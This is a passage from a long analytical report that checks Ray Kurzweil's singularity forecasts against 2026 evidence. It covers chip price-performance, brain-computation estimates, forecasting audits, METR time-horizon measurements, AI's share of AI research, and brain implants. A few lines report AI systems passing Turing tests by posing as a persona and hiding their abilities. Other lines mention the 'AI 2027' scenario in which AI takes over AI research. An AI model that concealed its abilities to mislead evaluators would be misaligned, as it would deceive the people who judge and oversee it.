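It is harder to say how much a long trend proves about the future. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin about Kurzweil's 2005 book. Tyler Emerson wrote that after a hundred years of exponential growth, it was the sceptics who needed extraordinary evidence. Another reader replied that anyone who accepts that the trend must end at some point is only guessing when. Computing kept improving exponentially after that, but the rate of improvement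 stopped rising, which neither reader had considered.

### What a dollar buys in 2026

Kurzweil's projections for the years after 2000 assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to cost at least a hundred times less than conventional ones. The fair comparison is therefore with an AI chip working on numbers with few binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second but reduces precision. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only 16 values.

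Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, is a good test case. Nvidia publishes its speed for several number formats. The research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that one chip costs about $55,000, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. US consumer prices have risen by nearly 90 per cent since 2001, so $1,000 then is worth about $1,900 now, or about one twenty-ninth of the estimated cost of a Rubin.

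| Number format | Operations per second per chip | Per $1,000 of 2001 | Kurzweil's formula is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 1.4×10^14 | 800 times |
| 8-bit | 1.75×10^16 | 6×10^14 | 180 times |
| 4-bit | 5×10^16 | 1.7×10^15 | 65 times |

Even this flatters the chip, since Kurzweil priced whole machines. Bernstein puts a complete rack of 72 Rubins at $9.1 million, or about $126,000 per chip, which more than doubles every gap in the table. (It is easy to go wrong with number formats. The news report credits a rack with 2,520 petaflops, or million billion operations per second, at 8 bits, but Wccftech lists 1,260 at 8 bits and 2,520 for training at 4 bits.)

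The formula gives the Rubin's 8-bit figure for early 2019, so the hardware is about seven years late, which is reasonably accurate for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead. But the delay is getting longer, because growth is now slower than the formula requires. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's formula requires growth of more than 110 per cent a year over the same period.

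Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips, so the second half alone would appear to support Kurzweil. Over a longer period, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, from 2016, whereas the formula predicts a gain of about 770 times. Epoch's measure excludes gains from using shorter numbers, but including the move from 16 bits to 4 would only raise the 37 to about 150.

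The recent rate also doesn't look like an acceleration over the long run. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that computing performance per dollar improved by an average of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to about 2000. Nordhaus and Epoch measure different machines in different ways, so the gap between his 55 per cent and Epoch's 49 per cent means little. Still, recent growth isn't much faster than the average since 1940, as it would have to be to fit Kurzweil's curve.

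Chipmakers also kept growth going in a different way from the one Kurzweil expected. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would take over. Today's AI chips are still integrated circuits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains how Nvidia specialised its chips for AI by adding 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores, units built for the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. It describes specialisation as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily". Some of these gains can't be repeated many times, since the length of a number already down to 4 bits can only be halved twice more.

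Computers also need memory, which Kurzweil's measure leaves out. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips double only about every four years, while their speed doubles every 2.3 years. Bernstein reports that flash memory prices rose roughly elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026. As early as 2005, Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, commented that his customers' work had sped up by a factor of two per decade because memory and disks limited the processors.

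If price-performance keeps growing at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 of 2001 money will buy about 10^18 operations per second in 2045, roughly one two-millionth of what the formula gives. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives an even lower range, 10^15 to 10^16, as most likely. That seems too low, since a Rubin chip doing 4-bit arithmetic is already near the bottom of that range.

By itself, the slower pace would delay Kurzweil's merger by only about four years. The ten or so doublings between the first working link and the millionfold gain would take 17 years at Epoch's rate instead of 13. If the first link worked on schedule, the gain, and with it the singularity, would come in about 2049 instead of 2045.

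### How much computing matches a brain

To turn computing power into a date for human-level hardware, Kurzweil needed an estimate for the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain, 2×10^16 calculations per second, in late 2023. He multiplied that capacity by ten billion people to get 2×10^26 for all of humanity, which $1,000 would buy in 2049. The estimate assumes that the connections between neurons do nearly all the computing and that each signal counts as one calculation. Kurzweil called it "conservatively high" and argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years.

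Kurzweil's 2024 book lowers the estimate by a factor of 200, to 10^14. Under the 2001 formula, this moves the date when $1,000 of computing matches a brain seven years earlier, from late 2023 to 2016. At Epoch's current rate of improvement, a 200-fold gain takes 13 years. His claim that the estimate hardly matters depends on the acceleration that has since stopped.

The lower brain estimate also happens to cancel out the hardware shortfall. Computers in 2023 were about a hundred times less cost-effective than Kurzweil had predicted, but his estimate of the computing needed to match a brain had fallen by a factor of 200. So $1,000 still bought roughly one brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he had forecast. The lower estimate may well be justified, because nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of a hundred, but the forecast deserves little credit for coming true only because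 the estimate changed.

Kurzweil has always said that human-level AI requires suitable software as well as enough hardware. For $1,000 in 2001 dollars, a Rubin GPU already provides about six times his new estimate of the brain's computing power at 8-bit precision, but whether it can do a person's job depends on the software it runs.

### Charts of milestones

The claim that progress in general is accelerating rests on different evidence. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the internet, showing how long ago each occurred against the time until the next. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero near the present.

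The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the lists that Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to 13 sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve. On that fit, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on. The fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because the same points can support either endless acceleration or an imminent slowdown.

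The choice of events is a more basic problem. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone lists one great milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten. The gaps shrink tenfold each time, the points form a straight line, and the line leads to a singularity today. A historian in 1800 with the same habit would have found one in 1800. Kurzweil responded to the charge of picking events by using 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums. That deals with his personal bias, but every list-maker tends to give more weight to recent times.

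The American historian Henry Adams made nearly the same forecast as Kurzweil a century earlier. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling. He generalized this into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a reasonable choice of leading technology in 1904, but its growth did not make everything else advance at the same rate.

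Critics make a similar complaint about Kurzweil's other charts, such as those of memory prices, internet hosts and gene databases. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* suggests that he cherry-picks, since he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. This is a serious objection to his 2001 claim that the law applies to "all of technology". The 2024 introduction refers to "information technologies like computing", which is much easier to defend. He can also point to fields that became information technologies, such as genome sequencing, where the cost has fallen by a factor of more than 30,000. But a law limited to information technologies implies less about the pace of life outside computing.

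### Research and productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that research productivity fell in computer chips, farming and medicine. If better tools had made research ever more productive, a constant number of researchers would have produced faster and faster progress. Instead, companies kept Moore's law going for decades only by hiring more researchers. By the end of the paper's data, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth steady.

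This counts against Kurzweil's picture of tools that make each step easier than the last. But it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, and the chip data give some support to one. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. The technology therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which puts the returns parameter r far above the threshold of 1. Progress was steady because the supply of human researchers grew slowly. That limit would disappear if AI did the research, although chip factories would still take years to build.

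Productivity, the value of what an hour of work produces, is the broadest measure of whether technology is speeding up. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984, or about 2.2 per cent a year, and by 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019, or about 1.6 per cent a year. It rose by 36 per cent in the first half of 1990–2019 and by 18 per cent in the second. Digital technology brought one period of faster growth, starting in the late 1990s, before growth slowed again. If productivity had followed Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, it would have grown about 11 times as fast in 1985–2019 as in 1950–1984.

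Kurzweil replies that official statistics miss most of the gain. He often says that a teenager's smartphone holds computing power that would have cost a fortune in the 1960s, yet the statistics count it as a few hundred dollars. He is partly right, because statisticians do struggle to measure free and rapidly improving products. But the old price greatly overstates the benefit, since hardly anyone would have paid a fortune for everyday uses such as watching videos. To close an elevenfold gap, the unmeasured gains would have to be several times larger than all the measured ones.

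### Demand for computing

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q 2005), which Quiggin published under that name a week before his review of Kurzweil, offers an explanation of why a technology that improves a thousandfold in twenty years would leave so little trace in overall growth. The explanation depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy four times as much, the elasticity is 2 and total spending doubles. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is about 0.5 and spending falls by 30 per cent.

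If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant to growth. Computers do the same things as before, only faster, and the rest of the economy carries on unchanged. If the elasticity is above 1, computing spreads through more and more of the economy, and those parts begin to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example is communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and jumped to about 70 per cent around 1990, once the signals became digital. He thought a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant. The knife-edge of the title is an elasticity very close to 1, the only case in which ordinary growth of around 3 per cent continues.

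In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity a bit above 1. He suggested it might stay near 1 because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computation. He called such problems "polynomial", but a reader pointed out that the word means nearly the opposite. Quiggin was unconvinced by the singularity, but he did not rule out an explosion in growth and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

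Nordhaus formally tested a similar idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth can explode if information easily replaces other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery. Signs of this should appear well in advance, including accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests on economic data, mostly from the United States, were negative. The other two, the share of capital in income and the share of information technology in the capital stock, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away. These tests are the best evidence against the claim that cheap computing had already caused explosive growth. They can't exclude a break in the trend, and the data end before the AI boom.

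Since then, demand for computing has jumped. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. A dollar also bought 2.5 times as much performance by then, so the amount of computing sold rose about fortyfold. Lower prices were not the only cause, because the products also changed and much of the spending is a bet on future customers. If price alone explained the rise, the elasticity would be about 4, far above the knife-edge.

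Quiggin reissued his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applied the argument to the AI boom, asking whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, he expects it to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged, and lose investors most of their money. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says no one can tell for sure. In that case, machines could still leave unenhanced programmers and mathematicians far behind, even though the economy would grow no faster than before.

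## Forecasts and test results on human-level AI

The credibility of Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI depends on his record as a forecaster and, increasingly, on tests of AI itself, because computing costs and productivity figures don't measure what AI can do. His record is considerably worse than he claims, but other forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates closer to his. AI now outperforms the best humans at some kinds of work but fails at tasks that an ordinary employee handles.

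### Kurzweil's record

Bill Gates thought no one was better than Kurzweil at forecasting AI, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86 per cent. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

Kurzweil counted predictions as "essentially correct" if they had not come true by 2009 but he expected them to within a few years. He defends this by arguing that the book gave its dates by decade. That is reasonable up to a point, since a forecast that misses by two years is still useful, but it means that some of his scores depend on new predictions.

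He also interpreted his old predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because they carried phones in shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted this as true because music players and cameras are computers. A talk he gave in between, *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002), shows more clearly what he had in mind. He said that by 2009 "computers will disappear", glasses and contact lenses would write images onto the retina, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world. These predictions did not come true on time, and neither did his prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year.

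Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two outside checks of Kurzweil's predictions. For the first, *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers scored 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, scored them separately. For the second, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong sent out 105 predictions in random order, and 34 volunteers returned scores.

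| Scorers | Year predicted | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Part of the difference comes from how people count. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and passed 102 of them. Splitting a prediction into parts can raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast got half marks even though its only bold part failed.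 Splitting can also lower the score. The volunteers unanimously marked five of the 2019 predictions false, and all five concerned virtual reality, so one wrong idea counted against Kurzweil five times.

The rest of the difference probably comes from who was judging. Readers of the first audit suggested that volunteers might not know about products already on sale, or that Kurzweil, who spends his life among prototypes, might overestimate how many people use them. Forecasters in general also seem to give themselves high marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist scored his own forecasts at 66 per cent correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct, slightly better than Kurzweil.

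After the first audit, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. This seems fair. Someone guessing at random would not get 30 per cent of such specific statements right, as they could with yes-or-no questions. But nobody knows how well another informed forecaster would have done, because hardly anyone else in 1999 wrote down so many dated predictions.

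One reader of the audits noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how fast hardware and biology would change but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. Human-level AI is mostly a prediction about software, while merging with it requires new hardware inside a living brain. He has already pushed back his date for that hardware. In the 2002 talk he predicted billions of nanobots working in people's brains by 2029, and he now expects the link to the cloud in the 2030s. His record therefore gives more support to his forecast of human-level AI than to his forecast that people will merge with it.

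### Forecasters and their own lifetimes

Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Some critics suspect that people who hope to escape death through technology choose dates within their own expected lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, stated this suspicion as a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, writing that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them.

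Kelly named the law after the journalist Joel Garreau and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1993 talk, Maes reported that the dates by which various people expected to upload their minds matched the years in which they would turn 70. She did not keep the data. Kelly collected a new set and found that about half of the forecasters expected the singularity before they died, assuming they lived to 100. Kurzweil turned 70 in 2018, so his forecast of 2045 does not fit the pattern Maes found, but it fits Kelly's version because he would turn 100 in 2048.

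Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used predictions going back to 1950 to test whether forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If people tied the date to their own deaths, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits and the correlation would be strongly negative.

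These results refute the claim that predicted dates cluster around the forecaster's death. Kelly's weaker version only requires the date to come before death. It is hard to test because a young forecaster could name almost any year up to 2080 and satisfy it. Wishful thinking may well influence some forecasts, but the data give no reason to think it explains the dates.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check. Kurzweil's forecast does not fit this pattern, since in 1999 he put human-level AI thirty years away and he has kept the same date since.

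### The 2029 date beside current forecasts

Experts used to give much later dates than Kurzweil's. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine learning researchers gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2060. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that date had moved up to 2047. But when the question was about machines being able to do every human occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had not thought carefully about either date.

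These surveys are also old by the standards of the field, and individual forecasters have since changed their forecasts substantially. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

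Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still gave a chance of about 20 per cent to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel predicts when AI will match experts, while Erdil predicts when it will do all the work, so they disagree less than the ten years between their dates suggests. AI could equal the best experts in 2029 and still take another decade to replace people in jobs that involve machinery, legal permission or the trust of customers. Kurzweil's prediction, like Patel's, is about matching experts, and it is no longer eccentric. Even 2040 is not much comfort to someone worried about being left behind, since it is five years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

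Armstrong and Sotala distrusted all such dates mainly because nothing like human-level AI existed to compare with the guesses, so forecasters got no feedback. That has changed now that new models appear every few months and researchers can compare them directly with people.

### The Turing test and a bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, for charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are much stricter than usual. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

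Language models passed easier versions of the Turing test some time ago. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. The chats were much shorter than the two hours in the harder version, but GPT-4.5 is also several generations old.

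The effect of the instructions supports Kurzweil's remark that, to pass the test, a machine has to hide its abilities. It also makes the test a poor guide to whether machines have surpassed people. Kurzweil may win the bet by its deadline, but that would mainly show that a machine can imitate a person for two hours.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the work they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the probability of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50 per cent.

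METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies several easily misread points about time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI usually finishes faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would usually be quicker.

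*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At that rate they double every 3.6 months, instead of every seven or eight. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 but still gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly what this report calls human-level AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

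The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the trend. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and it has been running out of them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates.

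Two outside statisticians have checked METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only five months of progress, so this hardly affects a forecast. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't guarantee steady progress in ability, and early progress may have looked fast because the steps were easy.

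METR published longer and more open-ended tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Where AI has passed the experts

Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that some problems yield to steady work and can be scheduled, while others need an insight whose date nobody can predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They doubted that anyone could date human-level AI because it might need such insights. Mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

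Other results followed within weeks. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. Two days later, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding shapes that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Generations of specialists had failed to settle these questions, so AI did better on them than the whole profession. However, AI's successes get more publicity than its failures, and P versus NP, the best-known problem in computer science, was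 still open in early December.

AI's lead over humans extends beyond symbols and proofs to persuasion, a social skill. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Donations are easy to count, though, and the lead may not hold for social skills whose results are harder to measure.

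### How much AI research AI does

An intelligence explosion depends on AI's ability to do AI research, and companies have begun to publish figures on it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). This figure measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a dead end presumably counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that the agents mostly build code and run experiments, and rarely do high-level planning. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was uneasy about the trend and called for a slowdown the same weekend the company described it.

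METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a better idea of how much AI assistance helps. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the assistant alone. The experiment was a small pilot with a single task, and the result was easy to measure by timing the program.

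Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its training runs, computing and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusions. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

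Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public case relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with checkable answers, so a doubling on the index might correspond to a smaller gain in the judgement that research also needs.

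Since the METR report, Tom Davidson, whose estimates of the returns parameter r appeared earlier, expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but the shortage could still come later, when many more AI researchers are competing for the same chips. Davidson's reading seems right, since one doubling is compatible with both an explosion and a growth spurt that ends.

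### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Much of the evidence for AI's ability comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

There are good reasons for the gap. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, and it is much harder to reward a good choice of research topic when nobody will know for years whether it was good. Checking also helps after training. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include a correct answer 97 per cent of the time, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, a person has to read all five. (Attempts aren't really independent.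 GPT-5 always failed at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and no number of retries would have helped with those.)

AI models have also fallen short of human standards in tests on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own AI capabilities index. In November, METR tested models on designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

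In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the time horizons implied by METR's trend with those that OpenAI and Google found for real work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These factors are large, but with exponential growth they translate into fairly short delays. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend. If so, the delay is getting longer. But four months is not much data, and since METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, Naam had to compare the companies' figures with an extrapolation.

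Mowshowitz and Naam both compare the present with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Within two weeks of each other, Mowshowitz wrote that reality was several months ahead of the scenario, and Naam wrote that it overestimates the length of tasks AI can do at work by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at how fast research goes and Naam at how much of it AI can do without help. A team can double its speed with AI assistants that only manage short tasks, but unlike full automation, this still requires people to divide up the work and catch mistakes.

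METR's own view fits this reading. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is close to automating it by the end of that year. For that to happen, AI would have to become good at the work it is now worst at.

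### What "permanently surpassed" would require

The argument that humans would be left behind first assumes that AI will permanently surpass human ability. To do so, AI would have to outperform the best people in nearly every intellectual field, and do it reliably. An AI that gets one task in five wrong has only an 11 per cent chance of completing ten in a row without a mistake, so someone would still be employed to check its work.

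Once AI is clearly ahead at a fixed task, as it has long been at chess, there is little reason to expect unenhanced people to catch up. Their brains hardly change from one century to the next, whereas programs can be copied and improved without losing what they could already do. The lead could still end if people enhanced themselves, or if a war or a ban eliminated the machines. AI might also never fully surpass people in work where success depends on what particular people want, because those people would remain the best source of information about that.

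No single exam could establish all this. A convincing test would let sceptics choose the tasks after the model was finished, so that nobody could have trained it on them. The tasks would include months of open-ended work, and experts would grade the results without knowing which came from people. Researchers would repeat the test every year with new tasks and list the fields where people still did better than AI. For now there are still such fields, but if AI had permanently surpassed people, the list would shrink almost to nothing and stay that way. METR's tasks on designing evaluations and judging arguments are a first step towards such a test.

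Some abilities will take years to test, however good the models become. Finding out whether AI chooses better research programmes than people do, for example, requires carrying out both sets of programmes and waiting for the results. AI could therefore have better judgement than people for some time before anyone could demonstrate it. It could also seriously harm people's position without ever surpassing them in everything. A machine that did most paid work better and more cheaply would threaten their incomes even if it was poor at philosophy.

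## Trials of brain implants, brain emulation and genetic enhancement

If machines permanently surpass people, enhancement is the remaining hope of keeping pace. People could connect their brains to computers, copy them into computers, or have children with better genes. So far, implants have restored some of paralysed people's lost abilities, researchers have fully mapped brains no larger than a fruit fly's, and embryo selection offers parents a gain of a few IQ points in their next child. Nobody has used any of these methods to raise a healthy adult's intelligence above the normal human range.

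### Implants that read from the brain

Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can pick up if it is very close to the neuron. The electrodes usually sit in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. A computer can learn which patterns of pulses go with which intended movements. When the user tries to speak or move a hand, the computer turns the attempt into a word or a cursor movement.

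The most impressive long-term results come from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model then finds the most likely words. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct.

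This has changed his life, but it would not help a healthy person much. The New York Times (2024) describes a study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words per minute. A comfortable speed for a spoken presentation is about 160. A healthy person who had the same operation would therefore communicate about as fast as with an ordinary keyboard, but would have wires coming through the skin and need about 20 minutes of setup every day.

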